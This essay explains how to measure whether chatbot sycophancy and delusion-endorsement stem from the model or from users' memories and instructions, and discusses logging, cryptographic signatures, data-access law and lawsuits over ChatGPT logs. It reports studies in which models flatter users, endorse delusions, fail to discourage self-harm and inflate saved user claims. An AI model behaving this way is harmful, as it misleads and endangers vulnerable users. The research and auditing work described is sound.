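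A third view is that testers should measure how much context changes a model's behavior, f(m, c) − f(m, none). Developers can't decide what users tell a chatbot, but they can train a model to be less sensitive to it. If one model reliably changes its behavior in response to a certain kind of note and another reliably doesn't, the models differ, even if the difference never appears in a clean session. Just as a glass is fragile while it sits on a shelf, a model can be susceptible to flattering notes before it has received any. Jain and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may depend on the interaction rather than being a fixed property of the model. Their suggestion is compatible with the third view, because the amount of sycophancy can vary with the interaction while the model's sensitivity to the interaction stays the same.

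A measurement of susceptibility depends on which contexts the tester chooses, and a long enough search will probably find some context that makes almost any model flatter the user. Some of the changes that context causes are also desirable, since a user who asks for harsh criticism should get it.

Susceptibility is still the most useful measure for separating a model's disposition from its context, because a disposition covers a stated range of inputs and a clean session is only one point in that range. Researchers also need the behavior's rate in clean sessions as a baseline, and tests of the product to find out which contexts are common enough to matter.

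### Removing one element at a time

Ablation means removing one part of a system to see what changes. The meal-kit user could ask her question 20 times in temporary chats that use all her personal context, and count the endorsements. She could then clear her custom instructions, ask another 20 times, restore the instructions, and do the same with her tone settings and connected apps. If endorsements fall from 12 to 1 only when the custom instructions are missing, the endorsements depended on those instructions.

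A researcher testing these features in a chat app should turn memory off last, because switching it off and on again may change it. On accounts with separate memory switches, she also can't turn off saved memories alone. If she has the text of each element of the context, she can avoid these problems by assembling the input through an API and leaving out one element at a time.

Removing one element of context at a time can mislead when the elements interact, as in the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues on 14 models. The table shows how many percentage points a profile and a long conversation added to the rate of inappropriate agreement, compared with a message without personal context.

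| | No profile | Matching profile |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 0 | +7.0 |
| The user's own conversation | +1.7 | +3.5 |

On its own, the conversation made the models slightly more agreeable. But if a tester started with both the profile and the conversation and removed only the conversation, agreement would rise by about 3.4 points. The tester might conclude that the conversation had been reducing flattery, and in a sense it had, because it separated the profile from the question.

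Testing every combination would reveal such interactions, but five elements have 2⁵, or 32, combinations, which take 640 runs at 20 runs each. A plan that needs fewer runs is to remove the elements one at a time from the full context and add each one alone to a clean session. With the full context and the clean session themselves, that makes 12 conditions and 240 runs. If an element has a very different effect in the two comparisons, it interacts with at least one other element.

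### Moving the context elsewhere

A tester can also copy the user's context into another account. In the meal-kit case, he would put the user's custom instructions and memories into a spare account and ask her question 20 times. If the endorsements appear there too, the copied text is enough to produce them with that model and product. If they don't, the result is harder to interpret, because he could copy only the context she could see, and her account may have used more.

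Giving the same context to another model tests whether the effect depends on the model. Jain and colleagues did this with their students' chats, and the size of the effect varied between models even though the students' words were the same.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach on conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, related to their chatbot use. Conversations like these can be very long. Jain and colleagues cite a ChatGPT user who became convinced over 300 hours of conversation that he had discovered a new mathematical formula.

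The researchers cut the transcripts into windows of up to 20 messages. For each user message in a window, the tested model received the original conversation up to that point and wrote one reply. The researchers did not add these replies to the conversation, so they never affected what followed. GPT-5.1 then judged whether each reply showed one of 16 behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic feelings for the user. In earlier work, this judging method had matched human labels about 78 percent of the time.

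When the models were given the same conversations, delusional behaviors appeared in about 16 percent of GPT-5.4's replies and 70 percent of those from a version of Grok 4.20, so the transcripts alone can't explain the difference.

The study also includes a near reproduction, in which the researchers reran GPT-4o, which had written at least 64 percent of the original replies, on the same conversations.

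| Type of behavior | Original replies | GPT-4o, run again |
|---|---|---|
| Delusional | 86.2% | 50.3% |
| Sycophantic | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| Relational, such as romantic affection | 67.0% | 36.0% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% |

The researchers deliberately chose windows in which the chatbot showed the behavior. This alone would produce a gap between the original and rerun rates, so these gaps can't simply be attributed to the users' missing memories. Suppose a model endorses a delusion in half of its replies to a certain input. If a researcher keeps only the conversations where it did so, the original rate is 100 percent, and a rerun will give about 50 percent even with identical context.

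Moore and colleagues acknowledge this selection effect and list other possible reasons for the gap: hidden system prompts, memory from other conversations, additional context, and different versions of GPT-4o. The model behind 26 percent of the original replies is also unknown. The data can't show how much each factor contributed. Choosing the windows by the users' messages, without looking at the replies, would have removed the selection effect and made the gap easier to interpret.

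A pasted transcript lacks the custom instructions, memories and developer's instructions that were in the original input. A short excerpt also leaves out the earlier conversation, which can change how the model responds. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent.

Even editing a transcript to make it safe to share can affect the result. The researchers replaced real names with invented ones, some with professional titles. They note that a title in a casual chat could look odd enough for a model to treat the conversation as a test.

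### Crossing models with contexts

A crossed design tests every model with every context. The smallest version has two models and two contexts. In this hypothetical example, each percentage is the share of runs in which the model flatters the meal-kit user.

| | Clean session | With her context | Effect of the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 40% | +38 points |
| Model B | 2% | 5% | +3 points |
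| A minus B | 0 points | 35 points | 35 points |

The user's context triggers the flattery in model A, but its effect is 35 points larger in A than in B. This difference, called the interaction, comes from the models, because both received the same context. A tester who used only clean sessions would find the models equally good, while one who tested only model A, with and without the context, would probably attribute the flattery to the user's memories.

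The memory and the model both caused the flattery in this example. Removing the context from model A cuts the rate from 40 to 2 percent, and keeping the context but switching to model B cuts it to 5 percent. Either change would have prevented most of the flattery. It therefore makes little sense to divide the 40 percent between the context and the model, since the context would account for 38 points and the model for 35, or 73 points in total.

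The two explanations suggest different remedies. The user can delete a note that encourages flattery, but that helps only her, while the developer of model A can help everyone with similar notes by making the model less susceptible to them. Model B had a low rate of flattery in the same context, so A's developer can't reasonably claim that any model would have reacted as A did.

Estimating an interaction takes more runs than comparing two rates, because chance affects four rates instead of two. With 20 runs in each cell, the 95 percent margin of error around the 35-point estimate is roughly 25 points. With 100 runs in each cell, it is about 11.

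The comparison is also less clear when the models start from different clean rates. If context raises one model's rate from 20 to 40 percent and another's from 2 to 10 percent, the first has the larger increase in percentage points, but the second's rate rises fivefold while the first's doubles. The 14 models in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study had inappropriate-agreement rates between 0.2 and 48 percent without personalization, so a ranking by susceptibility could depend on whether a tester compares percentage points or ratios. Reporting all the underlying rates lets readers check the ranking on both measures.

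In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment, testing each of five models with three amounts of conversation history. The history came from a 116-turn chat with GPT-5 Instant in which a researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn user who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name "Anima" and claimed to be conscious.

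Each model received no history, the first 50 turns or all 116 turns, followed by one of 12 test messages. In one message, the user considers stopping his psychiatric medication. Human coders scored each reply without knowing which model had written it. They rated several kinds of risky behavior from 0 to 3, such as accepting the delusion or adding to it. They also scored protective behavior, such as questioning the delusion or suggesting outside help.

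The same history had opposite effects on different models. GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with half of it and 2.12 with all of it. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant had low risk scores overall, and their protective scores rose significantly as the history grew. Grok 4.1 Fast already had a high risk score of 1.65 with no history, and adding the history made no statistically significant difference.

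A clean test, without the conversation history, would therefore have represented Grok's behavior fairly well but missed much of GPT-4o's risk. It would also have missed a strength of Claude and GPT-5.2, which became more protective when the conversation gave more reason for concern. Low susceptibility to context is not always good, because a model unaffected by the history would not have become more protective in response to those warning signs.

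The experiment used only one history, so it doesn't show how these models would respond to a different delusion or to a user like the one with the meal kits. Nicholls and colleagues also collected only one reply for almost every combination. They generated five more replies for two combinations, and the results were largely consistent. They tested the original May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the April 2025 update that made the model more flattering.

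### Paired accounts

Pasting text into a model doesn't test the product around it, but comparing paired accounts does. This method goes back to *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2013), an audit of Google Search by Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues. They created Google accounts that differed in one feature, ran the same searches from all of them at the same time, and compared the results.

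Each experiment also included two identical accounts. To test for an effect of gender, for example, the researchers created one male account, one labeled "other" and two identical female accounts. Any difference between the identical accounts had to be noise, such as the effect of an experiment that Google was running on some of its users. The researchers could then estimate the effect of personalization:

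effect of personalization = difference between unlike accounts − difference between identical accounts

They also reduced noise by sending all searches to the same Google address, since different data centers could return different results. They waited 11 minutes between searches because one search could affect the next. When they searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothing store Urban Outfitters, Google added results about Urban Outfitters in Hawaii.

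To measure personalization for real people, Hannak and colleagues recruited 200 Google users. Whenever a user ran a search, two nearly new accounts ran the same search simultaneously. After subtracting the difference between the two new accounts, the researchers attributed differences in 11.7 percent of results to personalization. The true figure may have been higher, because the experiment used a type of connection for which Google disabled some personalization.

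For the invented accounts, by contrast, only the user's location and whether the user was logged in had a measurable effect. Gender, age and up to a week of invented search history did not. The researchers suggest that Google may have used search history only briefly. A real account may also hold much more than a week of activity, so the result is weak evidence that longer histories had no effect.

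A tester could adapt the method to the meal-kit report by creating several new ChatGPT accounts with the same age, location and settings. The tester would ask ChatGPT to remember "prefers encouragement" in a randomly chosen half of the accounts, then ask the meal-kit question in all of them on the same day.

The 2013 design needs two changes. The tester needs many answers from each account, collected in temporary chats, because replies vary by chance. He also needs several accounts of each kind. Companies often release a new model to some users first, so with only two accounts, the one with the note might also be the one with the new model. With several of each kind, he can see how much identical accounts differ before he attributes any difference to the note.

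This design tests one known difference well, but it doesn't recreate a particular user's account. Even if the note has no effect on its own, it might have contributed to the original reply in combination with the user's other saved memories.

### When the model wrote the context

All these methods treat context as separate from the model, but context can be partly an effect of the model's disposition. The model may have written the notes that later steer it, or encouraged the user to say what the notes record.

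Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, studied this process in personal agents, AI programs that carry out tasks and keep notes for later use. In one case, a user insisted that throwing away belongings is never right and promoted a method called "Sentimental Archiving". The agent saved this as the user's preference. In a new chat, the user asked for a decluttering guide for a client without mentioning the method, but the agent still told the client to use it to catalog every item.

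The researchers ran 1,600 tasks with 16 models and two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In each task, a simulated user made a claim during a five-turn chat. The researchers then wiped the conversation, kept any notes the agent had written, and asked three questions in a new chat. Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1 percent of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6 percent of runs where it hadn't.

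That comparison doesn't prove that the notes caused the whole difference, because the model's disposition may be a confound. An agent inclined to accept a claim may be more likely both to save it and to repeat it later, even without a note. Some claims may also be easier to accept than others.

Changing the notes gives better evidence. When Mao and colleagues edited the notes stored by one model, MiniMax-M3, its failure rate on questions in the same domain fell from 36.3 to 30.3 percent in Hermes-Agent and from 37.9 to 31.6 percent in OpenClaw. The model had saved the claim in only about 23 percent of all its runs, so if editing helped only in those runs, it lowered their failure rate by roughly 26 points. This estimate is rough because the save rate covers all tasks, not just those in the same domain, but it suggests that the notes themselves cause much of the harm.

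In 38.8 percent of runs, the agents also saved a user's claim with more authority than the user had given it. A passing remark such as "I could use some encouragement today" might become "prefers encouragement".

The program around the model mattered about as much as the model. GLM-5.1 failed in 69.6 percent of runs in Hermes-Agent and 20.7 percent in OpenClaw. MiniMax-M2.7 showed the reverse, failing in 37.5 percent of runs in Hermes-Agent and 76.2 percent in OpenClaw. A chatbot's behavior can therefore be due to the product, as well as to the model or the memory.

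The feedback also affects how testers should read the 2×2 example. Suppose that model A's encouragement leads 30 percent of its users to build up contexts like the meal-kit user's, while model B's less encouraging replies lead only 5 percent of its users to do so. Across all its users, A would flatter in 13.4 percent of runs (0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 2). If a tester instead gave A the contexts that B's users had built up, A would flatter in 3.9 percent (0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 2). The second test would miss most of A's flattery, because much of it depends on what A said earlier.

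Replaying a transcript can also misrepresent a model's disposition. Moore and colleagues warn that the tested model might never reach the same point in a conversation as the model that produced the transcript. A model that would have questioned a delusion in the first hour has to continue a conversation in which the chatbot has agreed with it for weeks. This can test whether the model recovers from a bad conversation, but not whether its own replies would have helped to create one.

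To measure the whole process, a tester could give each model an empty account, let it talk with a user for several weeks and write its own memories, and then ask the test question. Mao and colleagues did a short version of this with scripted chats. A realistic version is harder to control because the user's messages depend on the model's replies, so two conversations that start the same way soon differ. Simulated users would make it cheaper, but they might not respond to praise as real people would.

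Nobody can repeat this process from the beginning for an existing account, because the earlier summaries can't be restored exactly. The meal-kit user can test whether today's notes trigger praise, but not whether she would have had the same notes, or the same plan, if the assistant had pointed out the $4 loss when she first mentioned it.

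## Records that would make a report checkable

Anyone testing the meal-kit reply has to guess part of the input ChatGPT received before it praised the plan, which wouldn't be necessary if OpenAI had stored that input at the time. The user can't make this record herself, because the product assembles the input on OpenAI's servers and never shows her all of it.

### What the record should contain

A record of one reply should let someone else assemble the same input again. The table lists the minimum.

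| Item | What the developer should record | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model and time | The exact version, rather than the name in the menu, and the time of the reply | Testing a newer model |
| Developer's instructions | The text, or an identifier that changes whenever the text does | Blaming memory for a changed instruction |
| Personal context at each turn | The exact text the product inserted, and where | Testing with the wrong memories |
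| Custom instructions and tone settings | The wording and settings in force at the time | Missing a request for praise |
| Retrieved chats and files | The passages that reached the model, with their sources | Mistaking remembered information for a lucky guess |
| Tool results | Each search or request, and what came back | Repeating a search that now finds different pages |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, reasoning effort and any seed | Comparing runs with different amounts of chance |
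| Safety notes | Whether the product used one | Mistaking a safety measure for a change in the model |

The record needs to include the exact inserted text because a list of memories leaves out their position and the wording around them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the position of a profile can matter, and Bensal and colleagues found that the way a prompt presents memories can too.

The developer also has to record the context at every turn, since ChatGPT may select different material for each message. Suppose a note about encouragement reached the model only at the user's second message, and the model then called her idea "promising". By the fifth message, the conversation would still contain that word but the note might be gone, so a record of the fifth turn alone would make the praise look spontaneous.

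The record should include each memory's date and whether the user asked ChatGPT to save it, because OpenAI's Model Spec gives a user's request different weight from the model's own inference.

In the meal-kit case, such a record might list the model version, a time in March, two memories ("prefers encouragement" and "is about to launch a food business") and one passage from a February chat, and show that there was no tool use or safety note. A reader could then test the effect of the two memories and the chat passage, and rule out her email.

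### Why a later export can't replace it

The user can export her account in June and look for the cause of a reply from March. But even a perfect copy of the account would not show what the model read, because the product selects and arranges the stored material first:

input = A(C(t), conversation, product version)

ChatGPT turns a user's personal context at the time of a chat into text for the model. An export made in June can show, at best, the context as it was in June, and ChatGPT may have rewritten its memories since March.

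Suppose the account still held the same 40 saved memories as in March, and the product inserted five of them. There are 658,008 possible sets of five. Most are implausible because the product would choose by relevance, but a tester who doesn't know the selection rule can't tell which of the plausible sets the model received. The rule may also have changed since March.

If a user turns off the setting that lets ChatGPT refer to past chats, OpenAI schedules the information ChatGPT remembered from them for deletion within 30 days. The original chats remain, but OpenAI deletes ChatGPT's summary of them, which is what might have reached the model.

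An export is still useful for finding the right record. The files that Dash and colleagues analyzed gave each conversation and each message its own identifier. If OpenAI kept snapshots, a user could quote the disputed message's identifier and ask for the matching snapshot.

### Four levels of evidence

The records a user can supply, or might one day be able to supply, support different conclusions.

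| Evidence | What it allows a reader to conclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shared link | ChatGPT gave this reply in this conversation | Whether the user had asked for such a reply elsewhere, and how often it occurs |
| Shared link with custom instructions | Whether the stated instructions are enough to produce the behavior | Whether the instructions are complete and accurate, and what memories or files added |
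| Full context snapshot | What the model read and, in most cases, whether the reply broke the specification | How often the same input produces the behavior |
| Developer's rerun on the stored inputs | How often it does, and which parts of the context matter | Whether the developer used the right input and reported every run |

A link to the conversation and a copy of the custom instructions are the best evidence most users can publish today, but the instructions are less reliable than the conversation. OpenAI hosts the conversation, while the user usually copies the instructions herself and may have changed them since the conversation. The instructions are still useful because a tester can try them in a spare account.

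A full snapshot would settle most disputes about the specification, since those depend on what the user had asked for. It would also let an outsider remove one element at a time, if they could run the same model. Often they can't, because the version in the app may not be available through the API, and the developer may give only an identifier for its hidden instructions. The outsider could then restore the user's personal context but not the rest of the original setup.

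The developer does not have this problem until it retires the model. Suppose OpenAI ran the stored meal-kit input 100 times and got 32 endorsements, then ran it another 100 times without the note "prefers encouragement" and got 3. This test could be done in minutes. The difference is 29 percentage points, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 10 points, so the note would clearly be responsible for most of the endorsements.

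A reply that involved a web search or another tool needs two kinds of rerun. In the first, the developer gives the model the recorded search results to measure how it responds to them. In the second, the model searches again, which also captures the chance that it searches for something else, but it then sees today's web pages instead of those available at the time of the original reply. Grok's split between "Israel" and "Palestine" began with the choice of what to search for, so reusing the same search results each time would have hidden the cause.

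Even 100 reruns of one user's context can confirm only that the behavior she reported is repeatable in that context. To show that the model tends to behave this way with other users too, the developer would have to run their contexts as well.

### Signatures and what they prove

A shared link opens on the developer's site, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ* tells people to recognize a genuine one by its web address. An exported file has no such protection, because the user can change "the plan loses money" to "the plan is excellent" in a text editor.

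A digital signature solves this problem. The developer first runs the record through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single letter produces a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same one. The developer then signs the fingerprint with a secret key:

h = H(record)

s = Sign(secret key, h)

Anyone can recompute the fingerprint h from the file and use the developer's public key to check that the signature s matches it. If the user has edited the file, the check fails. A fingerprint supplied by the user is not enough on its own, because she could edit the file and compute a new one. The developer has to sign the fingerprint or publish it somewhere she can't change it.

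A valid signature proves that the developer issued the record and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the record is complete, and either party could leave something out. The user might ask the same question 50 times and publish the one signed record that contains praise. The developer could make this visible by including the previous record's fingerprint in each new one:

hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

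A reader who receives record 50 can then see that it follows another record and ask for the earlier ones. Mondaq's *Is AI-Generated Content Discoverable?*, a guide for companies preparing for lawsuits, similarly warns employees not to edit or selectively copy ordinary chat logs in ways that alter their context.

Cryptography can't reveal an omission by the developer, because the developer can sign an incomplete record. But an outside auditor could test for omissions by creating 50 accounts, saving a known note in each, asking questions that make ChatGPT use the notes, and checking that the notes appear in the signed records. If the developer left such notes out of 10 percent of its records at random, the chance that all 50 would look complete would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. The test would fail if the developer could recognize the auditor's accounts, so they would have to look like ordinary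 ones.

### What users and researchers can demand

European law may entitle users to more of their data than a standard export contains. Article 15 of the GDPR gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company processes about them. Article 20, the right to data portability, requires a machine-readable format but covers only data the person provided, and only when the processing is automated and based on consent or a contract.

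Article 20 fits custom instructions and typed messages, which clearly come from the user, better than it fits a note that ChatGPT inferred from her chats. The note is still personal data about her, so Article 15 is the better basis for requesting it. A European user could quote a message's identifier and ask OpenAI for the personal context it inserted before that message.

She would get the inserted text only if OpenAI still had it. Neither article requires a company to create a record it never kept, and OpenAI's help page on memory does not say whether the company stores this text. A request can also arrive too late. The GDPR normally gives companies a month to answer and lets them extend this for complex requests, while some remembered information may be gone within 30 days of a settings change.

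Researchers usually depend on users to donate their data, as Dash and colleagues' participants did. Of the 80 participants, 27 lived in the United States, so people outside Europe could evidently get similar files, presumably through the ordinary export. One advantage of donation is that each user consents. But donors may differ from other users, and they can donate only what the export contains.

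Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers vetted by a national regulator can request data from very large online platforms and search engines, rather than rely on donors, to study systemic risks in the EU. The article covers only services that the European Commission has designated, which must average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Access to chatbot records therefore depends on whether the Commission has designated the service and which of its functions the designation covers. If the Commission designated ChatGPT only as a search engine, for instance, researchers might have trouble obtaining conversations that involved no search.

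The article also lets a company ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets. The article suits questions such as how often memory changes answers about elections across many accounts, but a single user with a disputed reply can't use it.

### What litigants have sought and obtained

People who sue a developer can ask a court to order it to disclose records. These disputes have produced far more chat records than any research project, but public accounts of the disputes discuss the conversations rather than the personal context used to generate the replies.

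In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide blame ChatGPT for his death. They quoted parts of his chats in their complaint. OpenAI called the excerpts selective in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. In December 2025, it added that the family had chosen to keep only some of the transcripts sealed.

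Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's argument that a "full reading of his chat history" shows ChatGPT did not cause the teen's death, and that the chatbot told him more than 100 times to seek help. Both sides rely on the same conversations, and the full history is better evidence than excerpts from either side. But the number of good replies doesn't settle whether other replies broke OpenAI's rules, and a transcript doesn't show which memories or hidden instructions shaped the replies. OpenAI's statement mentions transcripts but not memory records.

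Raine is now one of 12 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, which The Volokh Conspiracy lists in *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). A California judge granted a petition to coordinate them and put them on hold until they had a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), so most of the argument about evidence may lie ahead.

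Full chat logs are harder to get when the user is dead and the family has only what he made public. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself after months of conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusions. According to Fortune (2025), the publicly available chats contain no specific discussion of Soelberg killing himself or his mother. Her estate alleges that OpenAI refused to provide the full logs, as Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025) also reports. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the missing conversations would support the estate's case or weaken it.

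An estate may have no easy alternative to a lawsuit. The GDPR does not protect dead people's data, although EU countries can make their own rules. In the United States, a 2017 Massachusetts ruling found that federal law allowed Yahoo to give a dead man's emails to his representatives but did not require it to, according to veda.ng, a personal website rather than a legal authority. Chat logs and saved memories are likely to fall under the same law, according to the site.

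In April 2026, a woman identified as Jane Doe sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him stalk her. Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) asked for his complete chat logs, his account activity and OpenAI's internal messages about a safety flag on the account. Her lawyers argued that she couldn't get these records from anyone else. She knew of one conversation, titled "Violence list expansion", because he had shared a screenshot of it.

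The judge ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers the chat logs by April 17, eight days after she sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The application did not ask for the memories in the account or the text that ChatGPT inserted from them. She probably didn't need them for her immediate purpose of learning what he was planning. They would matter more if the case depended on why ChatGPT agreed with him.

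The largest disclosure comes from the copyright lawsuit that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that a district judge upheld an order in January 2026 for OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymized ChatGPT logs. The sample left out temporary and deleted chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill.

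In March, the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against copying protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers needed old logs, as a tester needs an old snapshot, because testing today's ChatGPT would show only how it behaves with the filter.

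OpenAI had offered to search the 20 million logs itself and hand over the relevant conversations, but the court did not accept this. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that if one side controls the search tools, the other can't check that the results are complete or try a different search. A rerun by the developer has the same problem, because OpenAI would choose the input, run the model and report the rate, and the meal-kit user would have to trust it on all three.

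In July 2026, the publishers accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and hiding its ability to search for their articles, and they asked the court to punish the company, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. *News outlets ask judge to sanction OpenAI in copyright case* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the publishers said an employee's testimony contradicted the company's earlier claims. OpenAI denied violating an order to preserve evidence or misrepresenting its search tools, and in August it asked the judge to reject the penalties, according to *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026).

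The court fight over OpenAI's logs was possible only because the company had kept tens of billions of them. Mondaq's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* points out that the dispute was over how much of the data OpenAI would have to produce, not whether it existed. No court can order OpenAI to hand over the personal context it inserts if OpenAI doesn't keep it.

### Privacy, deletion and safeguards

A snapshot would show much of a user's private life. In Dash and colleagues' study, 91 percent of participants had personal data stored in their memories, 54 percent had data in the GDPR's specially protected categories, and 35 percent had health information. If the meal-kit user published a snapshot to explain one reply about her business, she might also reveal a diagnosis that ChatGPT had mentioned in the same paragraph.

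She could keep the snapshot to herself or show it only to someone she trusts. That protects her but not the other people in it. It may include her supplier's prices, her sister's divorce and a colleague's email, and none of these people agreed to its release. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person's copy of their data must not harm the rights of others. Publication is also hard to undo. If a reader has continued a shared ChatGPT conversation, for example, the reader's copy remains after the original owner deletes the link.

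OpenAI objected to the order for 20 million logs on the grounds of user privacy. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* reports that the publishers argued a protective order already barred their lawyers and experts from disclosing the data without permission or using it commercially. OpenAI answered that the protective order didn't justify such a broad demand, and that even with such an order, "no court would require Google to hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages". The court sided with the publishers, partly because users had voluntarily submitted their conversations to OpenAI.

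That reasoning applies less well to a snapshot than to a chat log. A user knows that she has sent OpenAI the question she typed, but she may not know that ChatGPT has added a note about her fear of failure. But the meal-kit user would be asking for one record about herself, while the publishers received the conversations of a vast number of people uninvolved in the lawsuit.

Keeping snapshots also conflicts with users' wish to delete their data. In May 2025, the court in the copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve its output logs, including temporary chats and other data that it normally deleted after 30 days. Willison called this "very worrying" in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*. People had used temporary chats because they expected OpenAI to delete them.

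VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege* reports that Magistrate Judge Wang described the order as temporary and told the parties to plan a test of whether deleted data differed materially from the logs OpenAI had kept. Sampling makes sense for the publishers because they want to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles, and the court can do without the deleted chats if they resemble the others. But a user who disputes one reply needs the chat that contained it, and a similar chat can't replace it if she deleted it.

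For individual reports, a better compromise would be for the company to keep every snapshot for a short time, perhaps 30 days, and then delete it unless the user chooses to save it. The company has to create the snapshots automatically because nobody knows in advance which reply will cause a dispute. Deleting a chat should also delete its snapshots.

A signature would also let the user prove that her downloaded snapshot is genuine after OpenAI deletes its own copy. OpenAI couldn't then rerun the input unless she sent it back. Thirty days is also too short for harm that emerges slowly, as in the cases of delusion, where a family may discover the conversations only after many months.

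The developer also has reason to object, because people could study any safety instructions included in a snapshot to learn how to evade them. Even a yes-or-no flag for safety notes could help them, since they could rephrase a request until the flag stopped appearing. A user might also be upset to learn that ChatGPT had treated her as a suicide risk.

The answer is to give different readers different parts of the record. The public version could identify the developer's instructions by a fingerprint, so that two testers could confirm they had the same instructions without reading them. The flag could go only to an approved reviewer or a court, or reach the user after a delay. This would slow evasion but leave ordinary users unable to explain an unexpected refusal. Withholding the flag would matter little for the meal-kit reply, because safety notes are unlikely to have caused praise for a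 business plan.

### Redaction, outside reruns and synthetic profiles

Redaction means removing private details before release. With an ordinary signature, deleting one word makes the whole record fail the check. The developer can avoid this by hashing each item separately, together with a random number, and signing the list of fingerprints:

hᵢ = H(random numberᵢ, itemᵢ)

The user can reveal an item by supplying its text and random number, or hide it by supplying only its fingerprint. A reader can then verify everything she reveals and see how many items she has held back. Without the random number, a reader could hash a guess, such as "has diabetes", and see whether it matched the fingerprint.

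Removing private details from a record may hide the cause of the reply. In the copyright case, removing users' names probably does little harm to the evidence, because the publishers are looking for copied news articles. In a dispute about personalization, however, the personal information is what is being investigated. If the meal-kit user hides the note "has staked her savings on the business", readers may never discover why ChatGPT avoided criticizing her.

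Heavy redaction can also make records useless for other purposes. Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*, reports the publishers' claim that the data OpenAI handed over was unfit for analysis. This is one side's accusation, but a developer that redacts its own records does have the opportunity to remove too much.

Replacing a detail may do less damage than deleting it. Dash and colleagues trained language models to rewrite users' questions so that a memory system could no longer infer sensitive facts about the users. More than 94 percent of the rewritten questions prevented such inferences while keeping the user's intent, which the researchers measured by similarity of meaning. But a chatbot may still reply differently to a rewritten question, since small changes in wording can change how a model behaves.

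The developer could check this by running the original and the edited input and publishing how often each produces the reported behavior. If the original produced praise in 30 of 100 runs and the edited version in 29, the edited version would look like a fair substitute, but the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take roughly 650 runs of each version, which is easy for a developer but tedious for someone using a chat app.

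Redaction by hand is slow. When The New York Times resisted a request for records from its internal AI tools, it estimated that reviewing about 80,000 entries would take more than 1,300 hours, or roughly a minute per entry, according to Mondaq's guide. At that rate, a snapshot with 40 notes and a few emails would take about an hour, which is reasonable for a serious report but not for every strange reply.

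If a trusted third party did the rerun, much of the redaction would be unnecessary. A university laboratory or an independent auditor could receive the full snapshot, run it on the developer's servers, and publish only the rates and a judgment about the specification. Readers would learn that the plan received praise in 32 percent of runs with the user's context and in 3 percent with one particular note removed, without seeing the other notes.

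This is probably the best option for a disputed reply that involves sensitive information. However, the third party still depends on the developer for the snapshot and the model, so signatures and planted test accounts remain necessary. Some users will also object to any outsider reading their chats. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action by two ChatGPT users who allege that employees of other companies review conversations without users' consent. A reviewer should therefore see a snapshot only if the user has asked for the review.

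Wang and colleagues ask developers to supply anonymized or synthetic profiles. A collection of these would let many laboratories test a model with realistic personal context without needing a particular person's snapshot. If the profiles were synthetic, the laboratories could also publish their inputs.

An anonymized profile may still identify someone by her occupation, town and illness, which are also the details that make it realistic. Synthetic profiles are safer, but a generator that copies common patterns may miss rare combinations, such as a user who has put her savings into an unprofitable business, dislikes criticism and has spent weeks describing her hopes to the chatbot.

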